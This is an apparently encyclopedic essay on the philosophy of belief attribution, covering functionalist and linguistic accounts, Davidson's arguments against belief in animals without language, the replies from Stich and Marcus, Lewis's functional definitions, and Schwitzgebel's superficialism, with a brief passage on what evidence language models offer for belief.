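# Functional and Linguistic Accounts of Belief Attribution

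## What it means to attribute a belief, and what the accounts disagree about

To attribute a belief to someone is to say that she takes something to be true. Philosophers of mind use "belief" for any such attitude, and most beliefs in this sense are mundane, such as the belief that one has a head or that a coffee mug is on the desk. The word does not imply faith or doubt in this use, although the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that "I believe that" often signals one or the other in everyday speech.

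Most contemporary philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and its German translation "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition. Different attitudes can take the same proposition, as when one person believes that it will rain, another doubts it and a third hopes for it.

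Suppose a traveller at dinner with friends believes that the last train home leaves at ten. Her friends can learn this from what she says or from what she does. At twenty to ten she looks at her watch, turns down coffee, asks for the bill and walks quickly to the station. Her words can give the exact content of the belief, but her conduct is less precise, since she would also have hurried if she thought the train left at five past ten. Her conduct is also evidence of the belief only if her friends assume she wants to catch the train. If she had hoped to miss it and stay the night, the same belief would have kept her in her chair. To rely on her words, her friends must assume that she means by "ten" what they mean by it, and that she isn't lying to get away from the dinner. Usually words and conduct agree, and nobody asks which counts for more. Accounts of belief disagree about what to say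 when the two conflict or when one is missing.

### Distinctions that the dispute depends on

At eight o'clock the traveller is arguing about football, not thinking about trains, but she still believes that the last one leaves at ten. Philosophers call this a standing belief, and they call it occurrent while she is consciously thinking it. She presumably also believes that no train leaves at 11.17, though she has never considered it. A common test for such tacit beliefs is whether the person could quickly derive them from what she already believes.

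Calling a belief "occurrent" can presuppose an answer to the main question. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, observes that philosophers typically assume that endorsing a proposition in thought is enough for occurrent belief, and that occurrent belief is enough for belief. Anyone who accepts both assumptions has agreed, before considering how the person acts, that a sincere judgement is enough for belief, at least while the judgement lasts. A strict dispositionalist would object that if a belief is a lasting pattern of dispositions, a passing thought may manifest the pattern without being the belief.

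Belief also seems to come in degrees, called credences, which range from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The standard approach equates a person's credence in P with the most, in dollars, that she would, or should, pay for a bet that returns $1 if P is true and nothing if P is false. If the traveller thinks "ten o'clock" is three times as likely to be right as wrong, her credence is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, and she should pay at most 75 cents for the bet.

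Lottery cases are evidence against defining belief as credence above some threshold. Someone who holds one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery has a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose, yet many people find it natural to say that she does not believe she will lose and treats the question as open. She does believe that her son is at school, though with a lower credence. If both descriptions are right, no threshold separates what she believes from what she doesn't. The betting definition infers credence from a person's choices, but she can also state her credence as a number, which may not match the bets she would take.

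An assertion is a speech act that presents a proposition as true and makes the speaker answerable for it. The definition includes answerability because guesses and conjectures also present something as true in a sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* notes. The logician Gottlob Frege stressed that uttering a sentence is not the same as asserting it. For example, someone who says "If the last train leaves at ten, we should ask for the bill" has not asserted that the train leaves at ten. Philosophers disagree about what else an assertion requires. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) lists six main answers, including that an assertion expresses a belief and that it commits the speaker in a particular way.

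Assent is sincere agreement with a sentence, aloud or inwardly. A guest who hears "the last train leaves at ten" and silently agrees has assented without asserting anything. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* groups conscious judgement with speech because people affirm inwardly what they are unwilling or unable to assert aloud. A liar asserts without assenting, but her lie is still an assertion, much as an insincere promise is still a promise. The philosophers Max Black and Donald Davidson proposed that anyone who asserts something represents herself as believing it, whether she does or not. That would help to explain Moore's paradox, which is that "The last train leaves at ten, but I don't believe that it does" sounds absurd even though both halves could be true.

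Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle About Belief*, used "sincere" to rule out lying, acting, irony and the like. In this sense, it is a substantive claim that a sincere speaker believes what she says, and someone could deny it. The claim would be empty if "sincere" meant "saying what one in fact believes".

### The role a belief plays

A state's functional role consists of its typical causes and effects, including its effects on inference, action and speech. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of the role it has. Many of them never spell the role out, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects four causal links that recur in their work, all of them rough:

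1. Inference leads to belief. Someone who believes Q, believes that if Q then P, and is not already committed to the falsity of P will typically come to believe P on reflection. The traveller knows that on Sundays the last train leaves at ten, and remembers that it is Sunday.
2. Perception leads to belief. Attending to something in good conditions typically causes the belief that it has the properties one perceives. She looks at the departure board in good light and comes to believe that it shows 22.00.
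3. Belief with desire leads to intention. Someone who believes that an action would bring about a result, and wants that result, will typically form the intention to act, unless a contrary desire overrides. She thinks that leaving now will get her home, wants to get home, and decides to leave.
4. Belief leads to assertion. In conditions that favour sincere expression, someone who believes P will typically assert P. A friend asks when the last train goes, and she says "Ten."

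Perception and inference typically cause beliefs, and beliefs typically cause intentions and assertions. Since these links hold only typically, a single failure of one of them proves very little. Functionalists differ over how much weight each link should get. Brian Loar, one of the few who worked out the functional role of belief in detail, gave more weight to perception and intention than to inference and assertion.

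Assertion is therefore part of a belief's functional role, and a functionalist who ignored what the traveller says would be discarding evidence that is relevant on her own theory. The accounts disagree about how much weight to give speech. Functional accounts treat it as one part of what makes a state a belief, while linguistic accounts hold either that belief requires language or that sincere assertion or assent settles what a person believes.

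Suppose a traveller sincerely tells her friends that the last train leaves at ten, but orders dessert at five to ten. Proponents of every account would first try ordinary explanations, such as that her watch has stopped, she has decided to stay, or she has lost track of the time. Each reconciles her words with her conduct by changing some other belief or desire. The accounts can disagree if she knows the time, wants to go home, and still eats her dessert while repeating with complete confidence that the last train leaves at ten. Someone who lets words settle the matter will say that she believes it, and will look for another cause of her behaviour, such as habit. Someone who does not may say that she doesn't believe it, or that she is somewhere in between. Schwitzgebel thinks it possible that most philosophers who have written at length about belief would refuse to let words settle it. He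 adds that it is not always clear what they would say about a concrete case of conflict, so this is weak evidence of a consensus.

### Two linguistic theses

The phrase "linguistic account" covers two theses that are easy to confuse. One is that a creature without language has no beliefs. The other, intellectualism, is that what a person sincerely judges or says determines what she believes, even when she acts as if she believed something else.

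Wilkinson (2013), in *The Status of Delusion in the Light of Marcus's Revisionary Proposals*, describes a position in which the theses merge, and which the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus opposed in three papers. It holds that sincere, reflective and unconfused assent is both necessary and sufficient for belief. Intellectualism is the claim that such assent is sufficient. The claim that it is necessary is stronger than the thesis that every believer must have a language. Both imply that dogs have no beliefs, but the thesis about language still allows a speaker to have some beliefs, perhaps unflattering ones, to which she would never assent.

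What Kripke called the disquotational principle makes it easy to construct a form of intellectualism on which belief does not require language. In its simple form, the principle is that a normal English speaker who, on reflection, sincerely assents to a sentence believes what the sentence states. "On reflection" rules out slips and momentary confusion about words. A strengthened form adds the converse, that a speaker who would not assent lacks the belief, unless she is holding back out of shyness, secrecy or politeness. Both forms apply only to normal speakers of a language, so a philosopher could accept even the stronger one and still hold, on other grounds, that dogs have beliefs.

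Davidson comes close to defending the opposite combination. He argued that belief requires language, yet Schwitzgebel places him among the philosophers for whom choice and action matter at least as much to belief as sincere assertion does. Wilkinson reads him as treating assent as crucial to belief. The two readings are compatible, because an interpreter may need a speaker's sentences and still correct some of them in light of what she does. Marcus rejected both theses. She credited a thirsty dog with beliefs, and she called the sentences to which people sincerely assent "often poor indicators of what we believe".

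Intellectualism faces a difficulty even when nobody's conduct is at issue. Kripke thought the simple disquotational principle looked self-evident, and then derived a puzzle from it. Pierre, who has never left France, hears about London and assents to "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours without translating, and assents to "London is not pretty". He does not realise that the two names refer to the same city, and he withdraws neither statement. Once his French is translated, the principle credits him with contradictory beliefs, though he has made no mistake in logic. His statements are sincere and considered, but they do not give a clear answer to whether he believes that London is pretty.

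### The main positions

Six positions recur in the literature.

- Functionalism: a state is a belief because of its functional role.
- Dispositionalism: to believe something is to be disposed to act, reason and (on some versions) feel in the pattern typical of that belief. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* defends a version with feeling included, on which the traveller's belief is partly a readiness to feel surprise if she hears of a train at eleven.
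- Interpretationism: to believe something is to be a system whose behaviour is well explained or predicted by attributing that belief. Daniel Dennett's name for the method of prediction is the intentional stance.
- Representationalism: to believe something is to have an inner representation of it that is stored and used in the way typical of belief.
- Pluralism: "belief" covers two or more different states, for example one that guides action and one that is expressed in assertion.
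- Deflationism: no deep inner fact makes belief attributions true. They are useful descriptions of patterns, real perhaps in the way the equator is real, or they are useful fictions.

Several of these six accounts can be combined. Jerry Fodor was both a functionalist and a representationalist, who held that an inner sentence counts as a belief when it has the right role. Dennett's interpretationism is also compatible with functionalism. A dispositionalist can be a functionalist who defines a belief by its effects and not its causes.

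Pluralism draws on several distinctions that philosophers made for other purposes. Neil Van Leeuwen separates mundane beliefs, which guide everyday action and work well when true, from groupish beliefs, which work well when they signal group membership. Others separate belief from acceptance, a more voluntary policy of treating a matter as settled. In Michael Bratman's example, a man believes that a ladder is stable but, because he could fall, does not accept this until he has checked. A scientist may do the opposite and build her research on a theory that she does not think is literally true. If assertions sometimes express acceptance, what someone says can differ from what she believes without her lying or being confused.

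Some authors also use "deflationism" for the view that language models have no beliefs. That view is better called scepticism about model belief, because it is independent of deflationism. A sceptic can hold that people have beliefs in the fullest sense, and a deflationist can attribute beliefs to a model as readily as to a person.

### When speech is most of the evidence

Writers on belief long assumed that thermostats and chess computers count as believers only on a strongly dispositionalist view, or in some derivative sense. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, challenge that assumption. If their capacities for representation are complex enough, they may count as believers on a wider range of theories.

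Language models also change what evidence is available. The traveller's friends could check her answer against her walk to the station. A language model that says the last train leaves at ten o'clock doesn't travel, so there is no such action to check. If asked for advice, it may recommend leaving the restaurant at twenty to ten. This looks like the link from belief and desire to intention, but the recommendation is more text. Nearly all the observer's evidence therefore resembles assertion, and the link from belief to assertion holds only when the speaker is sincere.

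An intellectualist therefore has to establish that the model's output is an assertion, and a sincere one, before drawing a conclusion from it. A functionalist has to look for the other parts of a belief's functional role, such as whether the model draws the consequences of a ten o'clock departure in other conversations, changes its answer when it receives a new timetable, and, if it can buy tickets, buys one for a train that exists. The language requirement rules out the dog, but it rules out the model only if producing fluent sentences isn't enough to count as having a language.

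## Whether a dog that cannot speak has beliefs

"Thoughtless Brutes", an address Norman Malcolm gave in the early 1970s, describes a dog chasing the neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, so he rears up against the oak, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. People watching say that he thinks the cat went up that oak tree, and Malcolm thought they would almost surely be right.

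The people at the window have only the dog's behaviour to go by, whereas the traveller's friends also had her words. The dog's behaviour fits part of the functional role of belief well. He saw where the cat was heading, he wants to catch it, and he goes where a dog with that desire and the belief in question would go. But the link from belief to assertion is missing.

Malcolm thought that language made a difference. According to Davidson's *Rational Animals* (1982), Malcolm held that a creature thinks that p if it is aware that p, but has the thought that p only if it is also aware of being aware that p. On this view, a dog can think that the cat is up the oak, but it can't have the thought that the cat is up the oak, because that takes language.

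Davidson held that both take language. He gave at least ten talks called "Why Animals Can't Think", a title that he later admitted was tendentious, since his thesis was about language and not about animals as such. The thesis is also weaker than it sounds. He did not claim that thinking is a kind of talking, or that every thought needs a sentence to express it. He claimed that a creature has no thoughts at all unless it can express many of them and, above all, interpret what others say. (He added that he saw no reason to be less kind to creatures without thoughts.)

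Davidson also granted that people explain and sometimes predict what dogs and frogs do by attributing beliefs to them, and that people have no practical alternative. He denied that this shows the animals have beliefs. An observer who knew no engineering might have no better explanation of a heat-seeking missile's path than that the missile wanted to destroy an aeroplane and believed its turns would take it there. The observer might be justified but would be wrong, because the beliefs and desires that explain the path are those of the missile's designers. Nobody designed the dog in that way, so Davidson needed to identify something that belief requires and that only language supplies. He had three arguments that bear on this.

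### Whether the dog's belief has a definite content

The first argument concerns what exactly the dog believes.

1. A report of a belief can change from true to false when one description of a thing replaces another description of the same thing. Lois Lane believes that Superman is strong and does not believe that Clark Kent is. Philosophers call such reports opaque.
2. The oak happens to be the oldest tree in sight. If the dog has a belief about it, there should be a difference between his believing that the cat went up that oak and his believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight.
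3. In a person, other beliefs make the difference. To think of something as a tree, one needs many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, and burn. No single one of these is compulsory.
4. Nobody has any idea how to tell whether a dog has such beliefs.
5. So nobody has good grounds for crediting him with a definite belief about the tree.

Someone who thinks the dog has beliefs might report them more loosely, by saying that the dog thinks, *of* that tree, that the cat went up it. Davidson replied that with this wording the observer doesn't have to find a description of the tree that suits the dog, but the wording still implies that there is one.

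His own estimate of the argument was modest. It suggests, he wrote, only that there probably can't be much thought without language.

Several philosophers, including Colin Allen and Hans-Johann Glock, object to the fourth premise. A dog knows trees by their scent and by their use in marking territory, which people largely ignore. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dog may understand trees at least as richly as a person understands some things she plainly has beliefs about. For example, someone who hasn't studied chemistry can believe that boron is a chemical element while knowing almost nothing else about it.

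The scent reply is better than the boron reply. A person who believes that boron is an element may know little about boron, but she also has beliefs about elements, chemists and textbooks, and she can use the word "boron" to mean whatever chemists mean by it. A dog has no language to connect it to what other people know. The boron case therefore refutes the claim that having a belief about something requires knowing much about it, but a supporter of Davidson could say that belief still requires a network of other beliefs. The scent reply meets this requirement, because the dog's knowledge of scents, territory and the habits of cats is a network, even if it differs from ours.

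Behaviour can also separate some of the descriptions that Davidson thought only speech could separate. In a similar case from "Thought and Talk" (1975), a man who takes an apple instead of a pear may prefer what is on his left, what is red, or what he saw first. Davidson allowed that repeated tests make some of these readings likelier than others. With the dog, one could lay a fresh trail of cat scent to a third tree and see whether he follows the scent or goes to where he saw the cat run. No test of this kind is likely to show that he thinks of the oak as the oldest tree in sight, so the natural conclusion is that he doesn't, though he may still think of it in some other way.

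### Stich's doubt and Marcus's answer

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, accepted much of Davidson's point about networks but drew a different conclusion from it. In his example, a dog named Fido watches his master bury a meaty bone in the yard, then goes out and digs at the spot.

The case that dogs have beliefs rests on belief's functional role. If a man sees his wife put beer in the refrigerator and later wants one, he goes to the refrigerator, and it is hard to imagine explaining this without appealing to his beliefs. Fido's digging has the same structure. Dogs and people share so much in evolution and behaviour that it would be remarkable if a theory that explained dogs' behaviour without appealing to beliefs could not be adapted to people.

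The case against is that Fido understands too little about bones to have beliefs about them. He has no views on what bones are for, and he would take no interest in the bones of the middle ear or a blue whale's collar bone. A plastic bone with the right flavouring would fool him permanently, because nobody could explain the difference to him. We would not say that a person who was this ignorant and this unable to learn had beliefs about bones.

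David Armstrong proposed that dogs' beliefs do have exact contents, which "generations of work by animal psychologists" might reveal. Stich imagines that this work succeeds, and researchers find the complete list of shapes, textures and organic molecules that trigger Fido's bone-recognising behaviour. Stich argues that when Fido sees a bone, he still doesn't believe that there is a bone in front of him, for the reasons just given. Nor does he believe that there is an object with the listed properties in front of him, since he surely knows no chemistry. More facts about Fido don't help, because people can comfortably assign content to another creature's beliefs only when those beliefs largely match their own. Davidson thought that this shared background also had to be true, but Stich disagreed.

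Stich refused to conclude that Fido has no beliefs just because nobody can say exactly what they are. Nobody today could state the beliefs of a scientist in the distant future whose theory is unlike anything now known, yet it would be perverse to say that she believes nothing. The ordinary concept of belief combines a functional role with content that others can express. Our neighbours' beliefs have both, but Fido's mental states have only the functional role. Dropping the requirement of expressible content would allow beliefs with no obvious truth value, since nobody could specify their content. Keeping the requirement would make having beliefs depend on how closely a creature resembles us, a distinction that is no use to a science of behaviour. Stich borrowed his verdict from his young son, "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't," because he thought that the concept of belief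 could not decide the question.

The worry about truth seems exaggerated. Malcolm's dog barks at the oak while the cat sits in the maple. The people at the window know he has got something wrong without knowing how he conceives of cats or trees, and they can say where the cat would have to be for him to be right. If they can say that, the dog's state has a content that they can roughly express, and "a little bit" is too weak.

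Ruth Barcan Marcus removed much of the problem by treating belief as a relation between a creature and a state of affairs, actual or not, whereas Davidson and Stich look for a sentence that captures what is in the dog's mind. For Marcus, believing consists in being disposed to act as if that state of affairs obtained, given the creature's needs and circumstances. In her example, a thirsty man and his thirsty dog both head for what looks like water. Only the man could say that there is water ahead, but both are disposed to act as if there were, so both believe it. If they have seen a mirage, both are mistaken. The dog's belief does not depend on how it conceives of water, just as the man's does not depend on what he knows about hydrogen and oxygen.

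Marcus's account fits the dog better than it fits Lois Lane. If a belief relates Lois to the man himself and his strength, she seems to have the same belief whether she calls him Superman or Clark Kent, so the belief does not explain why she treats him differently under the two names. A follower of Marcus has to explain this by something else, such as Lois's beliefs about the names. Opaque reports are useful for explaining what people do, but that is a poor reason to deny beliefs to a creature whose behaviour we can explain without them.

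### Whether a believer must understand what a belief is

Davidson's second argument would, if it worked, rule out even roughly described beliefs.

1. Anyone who has beliefs can be surprised. If I believe that there is a coin in my pocket, and I empty the pocket and find none, I am surprised.
2. Being surprised, as opposed to being startled, involves noticing that what I believed was false. That is a belief about a belief.
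3. So a creature with beliefs must have the concept of belief.
4. A belief is something that can be true or false. To have the concept is therefore to grasp the difference between what someone believes and what is the case.
5. Only communication in a language gives a creature that grasp.
6. So a creature without language has no beliefs.

Davidson admitted that he did not know how to prove the fifth premise and offered an analogy instead. A man bolted to the ground can tell what direction an object is in but not how far away it is. If he could move, he could triangulate the distance by taking a second bearing from another place. Davidson suggested that two creatures who respond to the same object and talk to each other about it similarly acquire the idea of how the object is, independently of how it seems to either of them. Sorting colours, learning from experience and generalising to new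 cases, even successfully, are not enough to supply this idea.

The philosopher Donald Weiss had imagined a creature that seems to refute the premise. Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet, hatches on Earth and grows up alone, without language, while people observe him through one-way mirrors. One day he heats a piece of shiny metal and finds that he can't hammer it out. He tries again, paces about and sits motionless for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson agreed that if Arthur is surprised, then Arthur has reflective thoughts. But Arthur has never communicated with anyone, so Davidson's theory implies that he is not surprised, even if his pacing suggests that he is. Montminy, in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem* (2007), objects that Davidson's reasons show at most that a thinker must be able to triangulate with another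 creature, not that it must already have done so. This objection might allow Arthur to have thoughts, but it doesn't support attributing them to an ordinary dog if the triangulation has to be linguistic.

Applied to the dog, the argument runs into trouble earlier, in the step from the first premise to the third. Suppose that a dog runs to his dish, finds it empty, stops, sniffs around it and looks up at his owner. He expected food and now expects none. He registered the mismatch, but he need not have formed the further belief that his earlier belief was false. Davidson could reserve the word "surprise" for creatures that do form this further belief, but he would then need to explain why every believer must be capable of surprise in this demanding sense. "Thought and Talk" argues that nobody can have a belief without understanding the possibility of being mistaken, which is very close to the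 conclusion he wanted. Malcolm's distinction fits the example, since the dog thought that there was food in the dish but did not have the thought that he thought so.

In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published what became the standard test of whether children understand that beliefs can be false. A child hears about a boy, Maxi, who puts his chocolate in one cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to another. The child is then asked where Maxi will look for it. Most three-year-olds choose the cupboard where the chocolate now is, while most five-year-olds choose the one where he left it. Many developmental psychologists have concluded that children do not understand that beliefs can be false until they are at least three. If so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, Davidson must say that two-year-olds have no beliefs, although a two-year-old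 will ask for a toy and go to the drawer where she last saw it.

Psychologists dispute what the failures show. A three-year-old might understand that Maxi is mistaken but be unable to resist pointing at the chocolate. Researchers have tried to test younger children without asking them anything. Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported in 2007 that when a person was about to reach for a hidden object, two-year-olds looked towards the place where she would wrongly expect it to be. Other researchers have reported similar results with infants in their second year. Attempts to repeat the looking experiments have had mixed success, and some psychologists explain the original results by simpler habits, such as expecting people to search where they last saw an object.

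Davidson gains little whichever side is right. If the infant results are misleading, two-year-olds seem to have beliefs before they have the concept of belief, and the third premise is false. If the results are sound, children have some grasp of false belief when they can barely talk, which is hard to reconcile with the fifth. His best defence would be that such infants already understand a fair amount of speech, since his thesis requires a thinker to be an interpreter and he never tried to prove that an interpreter must also speak. He would then need evidence that infants understand speech first and that this makes their grasp of false belief possible. He would also have to explain how they learned their first words without believing anything.

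### Whether beliefs and meanings must be interpreted together

The third argument comes from Davidson's theory of how anyone understands a speaker. He asked what an interpreter would have to do to understand a speaker while initially knowing nothing about her language or beliefs. He called this task radical interpretation.

Suppose that the interpreter knows no German. He can often tell that a woman holds a sentence true before he knows what it means, and he notices that she holds "Es regnet" true on some occasions and not on others. This depends on both what she means by the sentence and what she believes about her surroundings. If he knew either, he could work out the other, but he knows neither. He therefore starts by assuming that most of her beliefs are true, which is called the principle of charity. On that assumption, since she holds "Es regnet" true when rain is falling near her,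 it probably means that it is raining. *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas) explains that the principle holds belief constant in order to solve for meaning. Davidson later divided it into two principles, one that treats the speaker's beliefs as largely true in the interpreter's view and one that treats them as largely coherent.

An interpreter who follows the principle of charity can still conclude that a speaker is wrong. One sunny morning the woman says "Es regnet" while a garden sprinkler patters on her window. The interpreter could revise his translation from "it is raining" to "there is a sound of water", but supposing that she has made a mistake fits better with the rest of what she says. Davidson thought we use the idea of belief to account for such cases, since a speaker can hold a sentence true when it is false. He concluded that we understand the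 idea only through its part in interpreting language. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* finds in this a third argument against animal belief, which Davidson left largely implicit. On this argument, if beliefs and meanings can only be interpreted together, a creature that utters nothing meaningful lacks part of the pattern that makes belief attributions correct.

Two other American philosophers also tied belief to language. Wilfrid Sellars modelled thought on speech and held that thinking, at the distinctively human level, is essentially a verbal activity. Robert Brandom treats believing something as taking on a commitment for which others may demand reasons. A parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things has no such commitment, because it can't tell what follows from a thing's being red or what would count against it. On this view the dog at the oak is in much the same position. He isn't answerable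 for his opinion in the way that someone who makes an assertion is. But answerability is part of the definition of assertion, and making it a condition for belief assumes what Malcolm denied.

The argument from interpretation faces a similar objection, and Malcolm's story is the counterexample. The people at the window interpret the dog charitably, assuming that he generally sees what is in front of him and goes after what he wants. When he barks at a tree with no cat in it, they keep that assumption and explain his barking by attributing a mistake to him, as the interpreter did with the woman and the sprinkler. They can therefore distinguish how the dog takes things to be from how they are, even though he cannot speak.

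Davidson could answer that the people at the window have language, and with it the idea of error, while the dog has neither. That is probably true, but it concerns what an observer needs to attribute a belief. To conclude that the dog also needs the idea of error to have beliefs, Davidson has to add that a believer needs the concept of belief. This is the third step of his argument from surprise, and the third argument is no stronger than that step.

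Without it, the considerations about networks and interpretation limit how precisely anyone can describe a dog's beliefs, but they do not show that he has none. The people at the window have good evidence that he thinks the cat is up this tree and not the maple. They have little evidence about whether he thinks of it as a tree or as a tall thing that smells of other dogs, and there may be no precise answer. "He thinks the cat went up that oak" is accurate enough to explain why he is barking there, but it should be read as a rough translation.

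## An alien that acts like us but has unknown insides

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who arrives by spacecraft, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and an activist for the Democratic Party. His behaviour is perfectly normal by human standards, but his internal makeup is unknown. He tells clients that the 1040, the main American income tax form, is normally due on April 15, and he has theirs ready by then. Unlike Malcolm's dog, he can speak, and his words match his actions. He may have something like a brain, or he may have no recognisable organ of thought.

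It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes the form is due on April 15, but philosophers disagree about what makes this true. Believing it may just be a matter of acting and reacting as he does. Or his behaviour may only be good evidence of the belief, which is itself something inside him that his neighbours have never seen. Functional accounts can take either form, and the difference would matter if someone opened him up and found something strange.

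### Why an umbrella does not define a belief about rain

Marcus's account of the thirsty dog is a traditional form of dispositionalism. The most ambitious form, philosophical behaviourism, aims to define belief entirely by outward behaviour, without mentioning any other mental state. If that worked, Rudolfo's insides would be irrelevant to whether he has beliefs.

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the standard objection in 1957. Suppose Rudolfo believes it will rain. He will take an umbrella only if he also believes that umbrellas keep water off and wants to stay dry. The behaviourist can add a condition, so that someone who believes it will rain is disposed to take an umbrella *if she wants to stay dry*. But then the definition of a belief mentions a desire. Defining that desire by behaviour would require saying that someone who wants to stay dry is disposed to take an umbrella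 *if she believes it will rain*. Each definition depends on the other, so neither gets rid of mental terms.

Desires raise the same problem. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block considers defining the desire for an ice cream cone as a disposition to grasp one when it is offered. But someone who wants a cone won't grasp the one he is offered if he thinks it is a tube of axle grease.

The same behaviour can also come from different states of mind. Hilary Putnam imagined perfect actors who feel pain but have no disposition to show it, and we can also imagine perfect pretenders who act as if they were in pain but feel none. Rudolfo might carry an umbrella every morning because he expects rain, or because he wants his neighbours to think he does.

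### Defining a belief and a desire together

David Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, gave a method that avoids Chisholm's circle. He introduced it with a detective who tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Among other things, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The guests have never heard the names used this way and the detective doesn't explain them, but they understand him because "X" means whoever did the things he attributes to X. If they then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they must conclude that X is Plum.

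Lewis thought that words for mental states get their meaning in this way, from a theory that everyone already knows. A very small piece of such a theory might go like this:

- Seeing dark clouds tends to cause the belief that it will rain.
- Putting on a silk suit tends to cause the desire to stay dry.
- The belief that it will rain and the desire to stay dry together tend to cause a person to pick up an umbrella.
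- Neither of them tends to cause this without the other.

We already understand "dark clouds", "silk suit", "umbrella" and "cause". The names of the belief and the desire are the terms that need defining, so Lewis's method replaces them with variables throughout:

*There is exactly one pair of states, x and y, such that seeing dark clouds tends to cause x, putting on a silk suit tends to cause y, x and y together tend to cause a person to pick up an umbrella, and neither tends to cause this without the other.*

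The belief that it will rain is then, by definition, the x of that pair, and the desire to stay dry is the y. In symbols, let T[b, d] be the small theory with the names of the belief and the desire in it, and T[x, y] the same theory with variables in their place. The statement that at least one pair fits, ∃x ∃y T[x, y], is called a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey. Lewis strengthened it to the claim that exactly one pair fits, and defined the two states together:

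⟨b, d⟩ = the pair ⟨x, y⟩ such that T[x, y].

This answers Chisholm's objection. The definition of the belief still depends on the desire, as it should, since people who want to get wet leave their umbrellas at home. But it describes the desire only as a state that silk suits tend to cause and that works together with x, without using the words "belief" or "desire".

The definition needs the clouds and the suit. Without them, the theory would describe only two states that together cause someone to pick up an umbrella, and any pair that fit this description would still fit it if the two states were swapped. Lewis was inclined to say that when two sets of things fit a theory equally well, its new terms name nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two. But he allowed for small mistakes. If the detective puts Y in the attic at 11.17 when it was really 11.37, his names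 still refer to the three people who come closest to fitting his story. Likewise, the common-sense theory of the mind can be wrong in places, and this wouldn't show that nobody has beliefs.

The full theory would contain every platitude about how mental states relate to stimuli, responses and one another, provided that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. It would define thousands of states together.

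One difficulty is that the words the definition uses may not be free of psychology. Block points out that movements that count as throwing when they have one mental cause might be a dance to get ants off when they have another. Describing someone as "picking up an umbrella" may also imply something about what they intend. Lewis's platitudes concern sensory stimuli and motor responses, so he could describe an arm's movement instead. That would make the theory much harder to write, and if Rudolfo has tentacles, it would have to cover those too.

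Lewis also wanted to show that mental states are physical. If the belief that it will rain is by definition whatever state has this role, and physiologists discover that a certain neural state has it in humans, then the belief is that neural state. The identity follows by deduction, so accepting it doesn't depend on whether it makes science simpler. Lewis allowed that other kinds of state might have the role in other species, and in Rudolfo it might be the pressure in a tube. Rudolfo counts as a believer if he has states that stand in the right causal relations, and his normal behaviour is strong evidence that he does.

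### Belief at the surface

For Schwitzgebel, Rudolfo does not need a particular kind of inner state at all. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, defends the thesis that whether someone believes something depends entirely on superficial facts about her, as opposed to deeper facts about her brain or the design of her mind. Philosophers can draw the surface in different places. For a behaviourist it is actual and potential behaviour, so even a figure of solid balsa wood would believe whatever a person believes if it always acted and reacted as that person does. (Nobody thinks that such a figure is physically possible.)

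Schwitzgebel counts more than behaviour as part of the surface. On his view, liberal dispositionalism, to believe something is to have a pattern of behavioural, phenomenal and cognitive dispositions. Rudolfo's belief about the tax form includes behavioural dispositions, such as telling clients the deadline and filing on time. It also includes phenomenal dispositions, which are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as alarm on finding an unfiled form on April 16. The cognitive dispositions include concluding that a client who gets back on April 20 will be late, or forming the intention to work the weekend before the deadline.

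*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* calls such a pattern a dispositional stereotype. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, and the list is open-ended, as it is for personality traits. Nobody could list everything an extravert is disposed to do, but people can usually tell whether a new example belongs. For Schwitzgebel, being an extravert is just having enough of the right dispositions, and the same goes for believing something.

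The dispositions hold only when other things are equal. Suppose Joe believes there is beer in his fridge but is too stingy to offer any to a thirsty guest. His silence doesn't count against the belief, because he is silent only when he has a reason to hide the beer, and he would still go to the fridge if he wanted one himself. Including experience in the account also helps it cover beliefs that people dare not act on. A Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong may never show it, but she disapproves of them and tells herself so.

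Liberal dispositionalists usually mention other beliefs and desires when they describe a disposition, so they don't try to meet Chisholm's demand for a definition free of mental terms. Schwitzgebel hopes to do without some of these terms eventually. Lewis's method could in principle replace all the cognitive terms together, leaving a network whose only other elements are behaviour and conscious experience. But experience would remain undefined, so a physicalist who wanted an account of belief to show how a purely physical thing can have a mind would still have to explain experience separately.

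Schwitzgebel argues for superficialism partly from intuition. He imagines an alien that sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees on our internet. It recoils and makes a noise that it makes at other things it finds revolting. It would think less of anyone who wore them, and would buy a pair only as a joke. It also feels and reasons like a person who finds plaid dungarees hideous, but its internal design is as different from ours as it could be while supporting all this. He thinks most people would say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous. If a being had our internal design but none of these reactions, and would happily wear a pair, it seems wrong to say that it believes they are hideous.

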